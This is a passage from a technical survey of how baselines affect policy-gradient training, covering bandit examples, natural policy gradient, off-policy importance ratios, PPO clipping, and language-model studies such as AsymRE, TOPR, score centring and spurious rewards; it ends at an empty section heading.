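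The revised experiment controls for variance but is less realistic, because it gives the agent the exact value of every action under its current policy, which a real learner has to estimate from noisy returns. The result also depends on the algorithm. When Chung and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient in the four rooms with the same control, either baselines above and below b* performed about equally, or the higher one kept the entropy up and lowered the returns. The clearest evidence for the commitment view outside bandits therefore comes from natural policy gradient.

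### Sampling every arm often enough

The trap depends on a feedback loop in which a bad update worsens the policy, which then draws the samples for the next update. Chung and colleagues show that breaking this loop removes the problem for any bounded baseline. They break it by sampling from a behaviour policy that gives every arm some minimum probability. Dividing by the behaviour policy's probability, instead of the current policy's, keeps the average update correct.

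Each arm's parameter then changes on average by α times the difference between its reward and b. Because b cancels when two arms are compared, after t updates the best arm leads any other by about αt times the difference between their rewards. Noise could still erase this lead. If m is the minimum probability, a single step can be as large as a constant times α/m, so the accumulated noise grows roughly like (√t)/m. The lead eventually outgrows the noise as long as t × m² grows without limit, so m may shrink over time, but more slowly than 1/√t. In the two-arm trap, the better arm's probability falls exponentially, which is far too fast to meet this condition.

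Mixing a fixed share of uniformly random draws into the policy is enough to keep it from getting stuck near the corners, and it turns natural policy gradient into EXP3, a classic bandit algorithm. The updates become noisier while the policy is still near uniform but much less noisy near the corners. Nothing similar is possible for whole responses from a language model, because there are too many for each to have a useful minimum probability. A more common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. It also keeps the policy away from the corners, but it changes the objective, which prevents full convergence to the best arm.

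### How far the effect extends beyond natural policy gradient

For ordinary policy gradient, by contrast, Chung and colleagues prove that with two arms and suitably shrinking step sizes, the policy converges to the better arm for any bounded baseline. The score shrinks as the policy approaches either arm, so the policy moves towards the worse arm slowly enough to keep sampling the better one. In their simulations, however, a negative baseline could leave the policy near the worse arm for a very long time.

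Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) tested optimistic and pessimistic starting baselines in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. Their bandit had three arms with average rewards of 1, 2 and 3 plus noise. The baseline started at +4 or −4 and then followed a running average of the rewards, so its optimism or pessimism wore off. Over 150 runs of 1,000 draws each, the starting baseline had only a mild effect on the ordinary gradient.

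The initial baseline had a large effect on the alternative estimator that Garg and colleagues proposed, which updates only the sampled arm's parameter and does not multiply by one minus that arm's probability. An optimistic baseline greatly helped that estimator escape from a policy fixed on a bad arm, and a pessimistic one did serious damage even when the policy started uniform. The ordinary gradient responds much less in the first case because it keeps the factor that the alternative drops. If the policy starts with a parameter of 10 for the worst arm and 0 for the others, one minus the worst arm's probability is about 0.00009. With a baseline of 4, that arm's advantage is −3, so the ordinary gradient lowers its parameter by about 0.0003 times the step size, while the alternative estimator lowers it by 3 times the step size. Under the ordinary gradient, an optimistic baseline can slow a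 policy's commitment but does very little to reverse it.

The alternative estimator has a strong effect because it is biased. Its average update depends on the baseline, and with the baseline held at 4, it pulls the policy towards a mixture of about 18%, 27% and 55% over the three arms. This effect is stronger than the one Chung and colleagues describe, where the baseline doesn't change the average update. Garg and colleagues make the same point, and expect a much weaker effect whenever the estimator is unbiased.

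The difference appeared again in Mountain Car, a standard control task, when the left and right actions were swapped halfway through training. The learned baseline had adapted to the old returns and was now far too optimistic. With the alternative estimator, the policy's entropy jumped and the agent recovered. With the ordinary gradient, the entropy did not jump, and agents with the settings that had worked best before the swap never recovered. A test with neural networks on another task showed the same pattern with smaller differences. In some tasks, however, a near-uniform policy explores badly, and a high baseline made performance worse. The experiments did not include PPO, the algorithm used in much of language model training.

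Two later papers apply the idea to language models. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. When rewards are 1 or 0, so is the quantile. If the share of right answers is at or below a threshold, the baseline is 0, so right answers have a positive advantage and wrong ones have an advantage of zero. Above the threshold the baseline is 1, so wrong answers have a negative advantage and right ones have an advantage of zero. With a well-chosen threshold, about 80% of responses had an advantage of zero. On Qwen3 models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the change steadied entropy and improved accuracy on competition mathematics.

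Wu and colleagues also derive a formula in which the change in entropy from one update rises steadily with the baseline. This formula cannot prove the commitment view for exact on-policy gradients, because to first order the average change in entropy depends only on the average update, which does not depend on the baseline. The formula leaves out the term that normalizes the policy's probabilities, leaving the average update of the biased estimator that Garg and colleagues proposed. This omission does not affect the measured entropy curves, but they need another explanation.

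Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, ran the largest test, using models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They varied the balance between successes and failures by dividing the negative advantages by a constant. Entropy collapsed when successes had more weight and rose when failures did. Too much weight on failures could block learning, particularly in the 7-billion-parameter model. They advise starting with the two sides balanced and favouring failures only if entropy collapses. The commitment view predicts these effects, including the harm from too much optimism. But policies with higher entropy did not produce more diverse outputs, so entropy was a poor guide to exploration.

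The sweep also changed the objective, not just the baseline. If half the responses to a prompt are right, doubling the weight on failures is equivalent to raising the baseline from 0.5 to 0.67 and multiplying that prompt's weight by 1.5. Decugis and colleagues attribute much of the rise in entropy to their optimizer, Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps. When failures outweigh successes, the words that the model never samples all receive a tiny upward push, which Adam enlarges to the size of an ordinary step. By their analysis, this push would be negligible with plain gradient steps.

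## The view that practical training breaks the invariance

The variance-only view and the commitment view both assume that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The proof of this invariance requires on-policy samples, an action-independent baseline and a linear update. Engineers who train language models usually break at least one of these conditions, often to save computing time, and the average update can then depend on the baseline.

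### Samples from another policy

Suppose a behaviour policy μ draws the actions, the algorithm computes the scores with the current policy π, and nothing corrects for the difference. Leaving out the step size, the average update is

E_μ[(r − b) ∇ log π(a)] = E_μ[r ∇ log π(a)] − b E_μ[∇ log π(a)],

where E_μ averages over actions drawn from μ. On-policy, the average score in the last term is zero. Off-policy it is Σ μ(a) ∇ log π(a), which is generally not zero because μ(a) does not cancel against π(a). It is the direction in which π comes to imitate μ fastest, and supervised fine-tuning makes the same update when a model learns to reproduce a set of examples. The baseline multiplies this imitation term by −b. Lowering the baseline therefore pulls the policy towards the behaviour policy, and raising it pushes the policy away.

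In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues express this as a change in the training objective. The baseline b adds a term to the loss being minimized, equal to −b times the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the behaviour policy μ and the trained policy π. A negative baseline penalizes distance from the behaviour policy, and a positive one rewards that distance. When the two policies coincide, the gradient of this term is zero and the invariance holds again.

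For a softmax bandit, the average score is μ − π. Suppose the behaviour policy μ picks a common arm 90% of the time and a rare arm 10% of the time, while the current policy π picks each half the time. Both arms give a reward of 1, so the true gradient is zero. The average update with baseline b, however, is (1 − b)(μ − π), which is (0.4, −0.4) at b = 0, zero at b = 1 and (−0.4, 0.4) at b = 2. If training continues on samples from the same behaviour policy, the current policy approaches (0.9, 0.1) with b = 0 and stays at (0.5, 0.5) with b = 1. With b = 2, it ends up always choosing the rare arm, only because the behaviour policy seldom chose it.

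This effect occurs even without noise. Smaller steps weaken the commitment effects, but they do not remove this one, because the curve that small-step training follows depends on b.

Some mismatch between the two policies is hard to avoid. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out that one program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients. The two programs may use different numerical precision or add the same numbers in a different order, so identical parameters give slightly different probabilities. Delays add to the mismatch. In long coding tasks, some attempts finish in minutes and others take hours or days, so one batch can contain responses from several versions of the model.

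### Importance ratios and clipping

Weighting samples by exact importance ratios removes the problem. In the two-arm example, the ratios are 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for the common arm and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rare one. With these weights, the scores average to zero again. But large ratios make the gradient estimate very noisy, so most algorithms limit them. Truncation replaces any ratio above a limit with the limit, and masking discards samples whose ratio falls outside a range. Han and Hu show that either method breaks the invariance.

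For each sample, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by the ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then uses the smaller product as the objective. A sample with a positive advantage therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a sample with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Because the baseline affects the sign of the advantage, it also affects which samples PPO ignores.

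The table gives the average update to the common arm's parameter in the two-arm example. The rare arm's parameter gets the same update with the opposite sign.

| Treatment of the ratio | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Exact ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Masked above 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

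Truncation and masking remove only part of the original pull, and the sign of what remains still depends on the baseline. PPO, by contrast, makes the same update at b = 0 and b = 2. With b = 0 both advantages are positive, so PPO ignores the rare arm, whose ratio is already too high. With b = 2 both are negative, so PPO ignores the common arm, whose ratio is already too low. In both cases the remaining sample moves the policy back towards the behaviour policy.

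All three ways of limiting the ratio add an imitation term to the gradient. This term may point in a different direction from the gradient, so it can change the direction of the average update as well as its size. If the two programs agree exactly, every ratio is 1 at the first update on a fresh batch, so that update has no bias. The bias appears with further updates on the same batch.

### Rescaling, Adam and baselines that depend on the action

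*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the earlier group with three right answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages change from 0.625 and −0.375 to about 1.29 and −0.77. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the samples are on-policy, this changes only the size of the average update for a single prompt. The update is a positive multiple of the average score of right responses minus the average score of wrong ones, however many of the group's answers are right.

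Over many prompts, however, dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction of the total update. In large groups, it multiplies a prompt's update by 2 if the model succeeds half the time, by 3.3 if it succeeds 90% of the time and by 10 if it succeeds 99% of the time. Prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore count for more relative to the rest. If the baseline were fixed instead of being the group mean, the division would also break the invariance in small groups, because the standard deviation depends on the sampled rewards.

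With the Adam optimizer, a baseline that changes only the variance of the gradient can also change the direction of the average step, because Adam is nonlinear in the gradient. For each parameter, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. That second average is roughly the squared mean plus the variance, so noise shortens the step. Suppose two parameters both have an average gradient of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their typical steps are both about 0.71 times the learning rate. If a different baseline raises the second parameter's standard deviation to 0.7, its typical step falls to about 0.14 times the learning rate while the first parameter's stays the same, so the average step points in a different direction. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant, such as the factor (G − 1)/G that a group-mean baseline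 introduces, has almost no effect under Adam because the constant cancels.

Many training programs also cap the length of the whole gradient. This shortens an oversized update without changing its direction, but it shortens the noisiest batches most, so the direction of the average over batches can change. The cap can also hide problems. Le Roux and colleagues found that, with a cap of 1, ordinary importance sampling worked as well as their own method. When they raised the cap to 100 and used data with 60% wrong answers, ordinary importance sampling damaged the model, and the share of its attempts containing bad reasoning rose from 12% before training to 31%.

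A baseline that depends on the sampled action breaks the invariance even when samples are perfectly on-policy. The average update is then the same as if the reward were r(a) − b(a). For example, if an engineer subtracts 0.2 more from long responses than from short ones, the policy learns as if long responses carried a penalty of 0.2. Such a baseline usually changes the direction of the average update. The group mean is an exception because its dependence on the sampled response only rescales that update.

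### Shifting the baseline on purpose

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) use the broken invariance deliberately. Their algorithm, AsymRE, applies REINFORCE to samples from another policy without an importance ratio and uses the baseline to control the outcome. They reason that a policy can learn from its own failures but has less to learn from another policy's failures, which it might never produce itself. A lower baseline gives successes more weight.

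The paper's main theorem describes where the average update leads a softmax policy if the behaviour policy μ stays fixed. The result changes when the baseline b reaches V_μ, the expected reward of the behaviour policy. For b below V_μ, each arm a gets a weight μ(a)(r(a) − b). Its probability in the limit is this weight minus a common threshold, set to zero if negative, then divided by V_μ − b. The threshold is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

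For example, suppose the behaviour policy in the earlier bandit, which had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, picks the three arms with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. V_μ is then 0.52.

| Baseline | Best arm | Middle arm | Worthless arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 67% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |
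| 0.52 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

A higher baseline leaves fewer arms in use. The best arm disappears at a baseline of 0.45 because the behaviour policy seldom picks it, so its weight is small despite its higher reward. All five limits improve on the behaviour policy, but none reaches the best possible reward of 1.

Arnal and colleagues then use each limit as the next round's behaviour policy. With a baseline of 0, every round multiplies each arm's probability by its reward and rescales the results. The best arm's odds against the middle arm grow by a factor of 1.43 each round, and its probability passes 99% after 18 rounds. With a baseline of 0.45, the first round eliminates the best arm, and no later round can recover it. Arnal and colleagues prove that the repeated procedure reaches the best reward only if the baseline is below some threshold. A very low baseline keeps the best arm but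 makes convergence slow.

They simulated this with 100 arms whose rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, using the average update at every step. The behaviour policy's expected reward was about 0.54. Many arms stayed in use when the baseline was below that value, but only one did when the baseline was at or above it. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps each, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

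This advice is compatible with the commitment view, which holds that a low baseline makes a policy settle too early, because that effect depends on the policy drawing its own samples. When a fixed behaviour policy draws them, there is no feedback loop, and a low baseline keeps moving the policy back towards a broad mixture.

Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. They refreshed the copy of the model that generated responses only every 250 updates. The baseline was the mean reward of eight responses plus an adjustable shift. Training accuracy improved as negative shifts got closer to zero, but collapsed when the shift was zero or positive. On Llama 8B, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 trained stably.

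The shift is small, but it changes what each group contributes. If three of eight answers are right, the mean is −0.25, and the advantages are 1.25 for right answers and −0.75 for wrong ones, which add up to zero over the group. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 makes them 1.35 and −0.65, which add up to 0.8. When all eight answers are right, each now has an advantage of 0.1 instead of zero. The same is true when all eight are wrong, so besides giving success extra weight, the shift teaches the model to imitate its earlier mistakes on the hardest problems.

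*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a separate test in which AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%, although AsymRE did worse on three competition sets.

Le Roux and colleagues favour a different remedy. They show that negative advantages are dangerous off-policy because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective can always improve by making a bad response less likely. This hardly matters on-policy, because the policy soon stops producing the response, whereas a fixed data set keeps supplying it. A sufficiently low baseline removes the danger by making every advantage positive or zero, but it also removes the information in the failures.

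The TOPR algorithm instead multiplies the update from each bad response by its importance ratio, capped at 1, so the push against the response fades as its probability falls. Good responses keep their full weight even if the current policy rarely produces them. In a test with Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, plain off-policy REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed into mostly invalid output, while TOPR kept improving. Training on right answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy.

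With the bad responses under control, the baseline mainly sets the balance between successes and failures. If rewards are 1 and −1 and a share p of the data is right, a baseline c gives right answers an effective share of

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline c on two sets of 50,000 responses, with 10% of them correct in one set and 50% in the other. On both sets, accuracy was highest when the effective share of correct answers was about 10–20%, and it fell markedly above 50%. Setting the baseline to the average reward always gives an effective share of exactly 50%, so the best baseline was above the average. In the set with half its answers correct, the average reward is 0, and an effective share of 10–20% corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8.

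Arnal and colleagues found that the baseline should be below the average, while Le Roux and colleagues found that it should be above. The most likely reason is that AsymRE keeps penalizing responses at full strength even after the model has stopped producing them, whereas TOPR does not. Arnal and colleagues also calculated the average separately for each prompt and replaced their data every 250 updates, while Le Roux and colleagues used one constant baseline and a single pass over a fixed data set. Neither result supports a general rule about which way to shift the baseline in off-policy training.

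### Imitation, pessimism or drift

Researchers agree on the algebra of a lowered baseline but interpret it differently. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits AsymRE into REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline, plus a regularizer, a term that makes the model imitate responses from its older version. On this account, lowering the baseline limits how far the model moves from its data.

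*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives the brake a more specific purpose, which it calls pessimism. A model trained on a limited data set can overestimate responses that the data hardly covers. The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, where the data is fixed in advance, is to assume the worst about such responses. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, minimizing the shifted objective is equivalent to a game in which the policy maximizes its reward under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data.

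Pessimism reduces how much the data has to cover. The guarantee for the group mean alone requires data that covers every policy the model might learn. With the shift, the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy the data covers well, even if the data covers others poorly.

The proof depends on a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. At the optimum, the penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward, so every response has the same net return. Subtracting that common value gives every response an advantage of zero, so the optimal policy does not change, whichever policy generated the samples. Cao and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimal policy generally remains a fixed point only if the algorithm uses the importance ratio for the whole response. Arnal and colleagues used neither the penalty nor the ratio, so the theorem does not directly explain their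 results. The theorem also requires a shift that shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, not a constant such as 0.1.

Marek and Ryabinin regard the same imitation term as the main cause of instability. They start from a constant reward of 1, as in the two-arm example, where the average update consists of nothing but imitation. For rewards in general, with q for the policy that generates the responses and s for the score of the next token, the average update after a given partial response is

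E_q[R s] = E_q[R] E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s).

They call the first term on the right the drift and the covariance the signal. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards.

Whether drift does harm depends on how the generating policy changes. If that policy stays fixed, the model approaches it and stops. But if the generating policy is always the current model plus a small constant error from low-precision arithmetic, the model can drift indefinitely in the direction of the error. Each update moves the model towards the erroneous version, and the generating program then copies the new parameters and introduces the same error again.

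To test this, Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and altered the parameters of the copy that generated the responses. When that copy never changed during training, only rewards of 1 and 0 were stable. When it followed the model, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable, and subtracting the group mean was the most stable. Arnal and colleagues kept their copy fixed for 250 updates, which is closer to the first case and may explain why a pull towards the behaviour policy helped them.

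The group mean reduces drift but does not remove it, because drift arises at every token. The expected advantage is positive after a promising partial response and negative after one that already contains an error. The model therefore moves towards the generating policy in the first case and away from it in the second, even if the next token has no effect on the reward. A baseline equal to the exact expected reward after each partial response would cancel the drift on average, but it would require a second learned function.

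Score centring achieves the same average update without that function. At each token, it subtracts the average score under the generating policy from the score of the sampled token. This is practical because the vocabulary is finite, and using only the 128 most likely tokens worked as well as using all of them. In the two-arm example, it subtracts (0.4, −0.4) from each score, so if both arms give a reward of 1, the average update is zero for any baseline.

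Centring restores the invariance but does not fully restore the on-policy gradient. If the common arm has reward 1 and the rare arm has reward 0, the centred update is (0.09, −0.09), while the true gradient is (0.25, −0.25). Both point in the same direction, as they always do with two arms, but with more arms their directions can differ.

Han and Hu explain that the extra centring step is unnecessary if the algorithm uses one importance ratio for the whole response, because the group mean already removes the average score. Centring is necessary with a separate ratio for each token, which is the usual practice, because limiting the ratios then leaves a bias that the group mean cannot remove. The average score depends on the partial response, so it varies within the group.

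Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with increasingly coarse arithmetic in the generating program. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. With the most severe rounding, score centring reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12% and every other method less than 5%. They used such a severe mismatch between the generating and training programs as a substitute for much longer runs with a milder one, so the figures do not show how much centring helps in ordinary training.

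Restoring the invariance also does not guarantee stability. With no shift, AsymRE's update, averaged over whole responses, is proportional to the covariance between reward and score. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change that update, yet all seven Llama runs that used it collapsed. In Marek and Ryabinin's test with a copy of the policy that changed only every 64 updates, score centring did best in combination with importance ratios, which partly correct for the remaining difference between the policies.

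### Rewards that carry no information

If clipping can move a policy by itself, training might change a model even when the rewards are meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often brought no gain for Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

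With random rewards and no clipping, the average update should be zero, because the reward is independent of the response and subtracting the group mean makes positive and negative advantages equally likely. Dividing by the standard deviation preserves this symmetry. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which they argued strengthens behaviors the model already has. When they turned clipping off, random rewards brought little or no improvement on average.

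A token's starting probability determines how clipping affects it. When ε is 0.2, a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase. Its lower limit is 0.68, and below that clipping cancels further decreases but still allows increases. A token that starts at 0.01 has limits of 0.012 and 0.008, so clipping can stop both increases and decreases. Random updates can therefore raise the probabilities of likely tokens more easily than lower them.

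The two-arm table shows the same bias. A random advantage of 1 or −1 corresponds to an even mixture of b = 0 and b = 2. Without correction the two updates cancel, but under PPO clipping they average 0.25 in favour of the common arm. In Qwen2.5-Math, the common habit was reasoning by writing code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, and the habit happened to correlate with correct answers.

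Chen and colleagues dispute the link between clipping and accuracy. They derive limits on the clipping bias and conclude that it is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, but this alone does not make it more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the idea that the effect is specific to Qwen. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation and found that random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse.

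Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in language model training, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review treats the cause as unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

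A clipped update can have a nonzero average even if the reward is random, and the dispute over accuracy doesn't change that. But the random-reward experiments are only indirect evidence about baselines, because they varied the reward and the clipping but kept the group mean as the baseline.

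## Whether the final policy depends on the baseline or only the route to it

In off-policy training, a baseline can change the final policy because it changes the average update. In on-policy training, it can do so only by changing the path a run takes, and whether that changes the limit of training depends on the algorithm. Theorists have proved that the baseline can change the limit for natural policy gradient but cannot for ordinary softmax policy gradient on a bandit. Even with the ordinary gradient, the baseline can affect how long a run takes to reach the limit, and that time can be far longer than any training budget.

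### How fast a policy can commit and still recover

On-policy training is hard to analyse because each update changes the policy that draws the next sample. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, separated updating from sampling by asking how the policy would change if the same arm came up every time. Let π_t(a) be the probability of arm a after t such updates. The committal rate of an algorithm on arm a is

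κ = sup { p ≥ 0 : t^p (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows }.

Here 1 − π_t(a) is the chance of drawing any arm other than a, and the committal rate κ is the power of 1/t at which that chance shrinks. The rate is 2 if the chance shrinks like 1/t², infinite if it shrinks exponentially, and 0 if it never approaches zero.

The critical value is 1, and two simple products show why. Suppose that the chance of drawing another arm at update t is 1/t². Starting from t = 2, the chance of drawing no other arm up to update n is

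(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/n²) = (n + 1)/(2n),

which tends to 1/2. Half of all runs would therefore draw the same arm forever. If the chance at update t is 1/t instead, the product is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/n) = 1/n,

which tends to 0, so with probability 1 a run eventually draws another arm. It may take a very long time, though. One run in a thousand has still drawn nothing else after 1,000 updates, and the average wait is infinite.

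Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can reach the best arm with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse arm. This condition is not sufficient, because a policy that never changes has a committal rate of 0 on every arm but never learns.

### Natural policy gradient

Without a baseline, natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate on any arm with a positive reward. The bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 again provides an example, this time with a step size of 1 and a policy that gives the middle arm 50%, the worthless arm 45% and the best arm 5%. Each draw of the middle arm adds at least 0.7 to its parameter and so at least doubles its odds, which are its probability divided by that of the other two arms together. After ten draws of the middle arm in a row, the chance of drawing any other arm is about 1 in 3,000. From the start, the run has about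 a 33% chance of never drawing another arm.

The value baseline V slows this down because the advantage of an arm shrinks as the arm becomes more likely:

r(a) − V = Σ π(a′) (r(a) − r(a′)), with the sum running over the other arms.

Every term in the advantage contains the probability of some other arm, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the advantage cannot exceed 1 − π(a). In the example it is 0.6 × (1 − π(a)), where 0.6 is the middle arm's average lead over the other two. Natural policy gradient divides this by π(a), so the middle arm's parameter rises by 0.6 divided by its odds. Each draw therefore adds about 0.6 to the odds instead of doubling them. It now takes about 5,000 draws in a row, instead of ten, for the chance of another arm to fall to 1 in 3,000. Since the odds grow linearly, that chance shrinks like 1/t after t draws, and the committal rate is exactly 1.

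So the policy eventually draws another arm. If it draws the best arm, dividing by that arm's tiny probability moves the policy almost entirely to that arm in a single step. If it draws the worthless arm, that arm's probability falls to nearly zero. The best arm then holds nearly all of the probability that is not on the middle arm, and V rises above 0.7, so every further draw of the middle arm makes that arm less likely.

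*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* gives the general proof that training with the true value baseline converges to the best arm at a rate of 1/t from any starting point. Without reward noise, a constant step size is enough, and no update can lower the expected reward, whichever arm is sampled. A similar theorem holds for tasks with many states if the algorithm has the exact value of every action and training can start in any state.

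The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance does not explain this success. Suppose the middle arm has a probability of 99.8% and the other two have 0.1% each. In units of the squared step size, the variance of the update is about 1,000 without a baseline and about 580 with the value baseline. If the best arm has the 99.8% probability instead, the variance is about 490 without a baseline and 1,090 with it. The value baseline therefore makes the updates noisier near the optimal policy, but training still converges to that policy.

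The version of the theorem for noisy rewards is weaker evidence on this point. It uses a step size proportional to π(a) |r(a) − V|, where the factor π(a) cancels the division by π(a) that makes natural policy gradient steps so large, so the steps are bounded. But because the step size also depends on the sampled arm, the average update is no longer independent of the baseline. The method is also impractical, since both the step size and the baseline require the true average reward of every arm. The paper leaves baselines estimated from data as an open question.

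A simulation in the same paper shows how long the limit can take to appear. The bandit had 20 arms, with average rewards of about 0.97 for the best and 0.95 for the second best. The noise was large, with the best arm returning either −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best arm, and its expected reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before rising to 0.97. This start was a deliberate worst case, and the plateau lowered reward by only 0.02 per draw. But a run stopped after a million updates would have seemed to have converged to the second-best arm.

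Natural policy gradient behaves differently in the limit with other baselines. With a constant baseline above every reward, the policy never settles. Chung and colleagues' gap baseline, which lies between the two highest rewards, gives an infinite committal rate on the best arm and a rate of 0 on all the others, and the policy converges to the best arm exponentially fast. Mei and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an algorithm that commits equally fast to the best arm and to some worse arm cannot shrink its shortfall faster than 1/t without sometimes converging to the wrong arm. The gap baseline avoids this trade-off only because whoever sets it already knows the best arm's approximate reward.

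An engineer who prefers speed can accept some failures and run the algorithm several times. If each run fails a third of the time, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 0.4%. Mei and colleagues suggest that such failures are why engineers often need several random seeds with PPO, which they regard as a descendant of natural policy gradient. Their theorems apply to rewards without noise and do not cover PPO's clipping, so this explanation is a conjecture. The theorems also hold for updates that average over a batch of fixed size, so a larger batch does not by itself remove the risk of failure.

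### The ordinary policy gradient

Ordinary softmax gradient updates slow down even without a baseline. When the algorithm draws arm a, it changes that arm's parameter by α (1 − π(a)) (r − b), and the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks as the arm becomes more likely. In a bandit with two arms, each draw of a nearly certain arm adds about 2α(r − b) to its odds. If the arm's reward is 0.7 and the step size is 1, the odds rise by about 1.4 per draw with no baseline and 3.4 per draw with a baseline of −1. The odds grow faster with the lower baseline, but still linearly in the number of draws, so the committal rate is still 1. If the baseline is higher than the arm's reward, the odds fall.

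*Small steps no more* (2024), by several of the same theorists, proves that this algorithm converges to the best arm with probability 1 for any constant step size. Earlier proofs needed small or shrinking steps to control the noise. The new proof instead relies on how often the algorithm samples each arm.

1. An arm that comes up only finitely often keeps a finite parameter. Its own draws move the parameter a finite number of times, and the small shifts it receives when other arms come up have a finite sum.
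2. No arm can be the only one that comes up forever. If one were, the other arms' parameters would stay finite by step 1. The sum of 1 − π(a) over all updates would also be finite, so the favoured arm's parameter would stay finite too. Every arm would then keep at least some fixed probability, and the policy would have to draw them all infinitely often, which is a contradiction.
3. At least two arms therefore come up infinitely often. The worst of these eventually earns less than the policy's average, so its parameter falls on average. If the best arm were not among them, its parameter would stay finite, and the worst arm could not keep coming up so much more often. The best arm must therefore be among them, and the others lose their probability one by one, starting with the worst.

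Without a baseline, natural policy gradient fails at step 2 because every draw adds at least a fixed amount to the favoured arm's parameter, which grows without limit.

The theorem describes training without a baseline, but it also covers every constant baseline. Subtracting b from every reward gives a new bandit whose rewards are still bounded and in the same order. Training on the original bandit with baseline b gives the same updates as training on the new bandit without a baseline. Since the theorem holds for rewards of either sign, training converges to the same best arm with or without the constant baseline, even if b is far below or far above every reward.

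The table compares the cases for bandits without reward noise.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Committal rate on a worse arm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | None, with positive rewards | Infinite | Sometimes a wrong arm |
| Natural policy gradient | Value baseline | At most 1 | Best arm |
| Natural policy gradient | Between the two highest rewards | 0 | Best arm |
| Natural policy gradient | Above every reward | 0 | None |
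| Ordinary softmax gradient | Any constant | At most 1 | Best arm |

The result for the ordinary gradient assumes a bandit task, with a single state and a finite number of arms, and a tabular policy, with a separate parameter for each arm. It also assumes that no two arms have the same average reward, so the theorem does not determine which of several tied arms a run would converge to. The researchers believe that convergence does not require this last assumption, but they have not proved it.

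### Baselines that change and arms that share parameters

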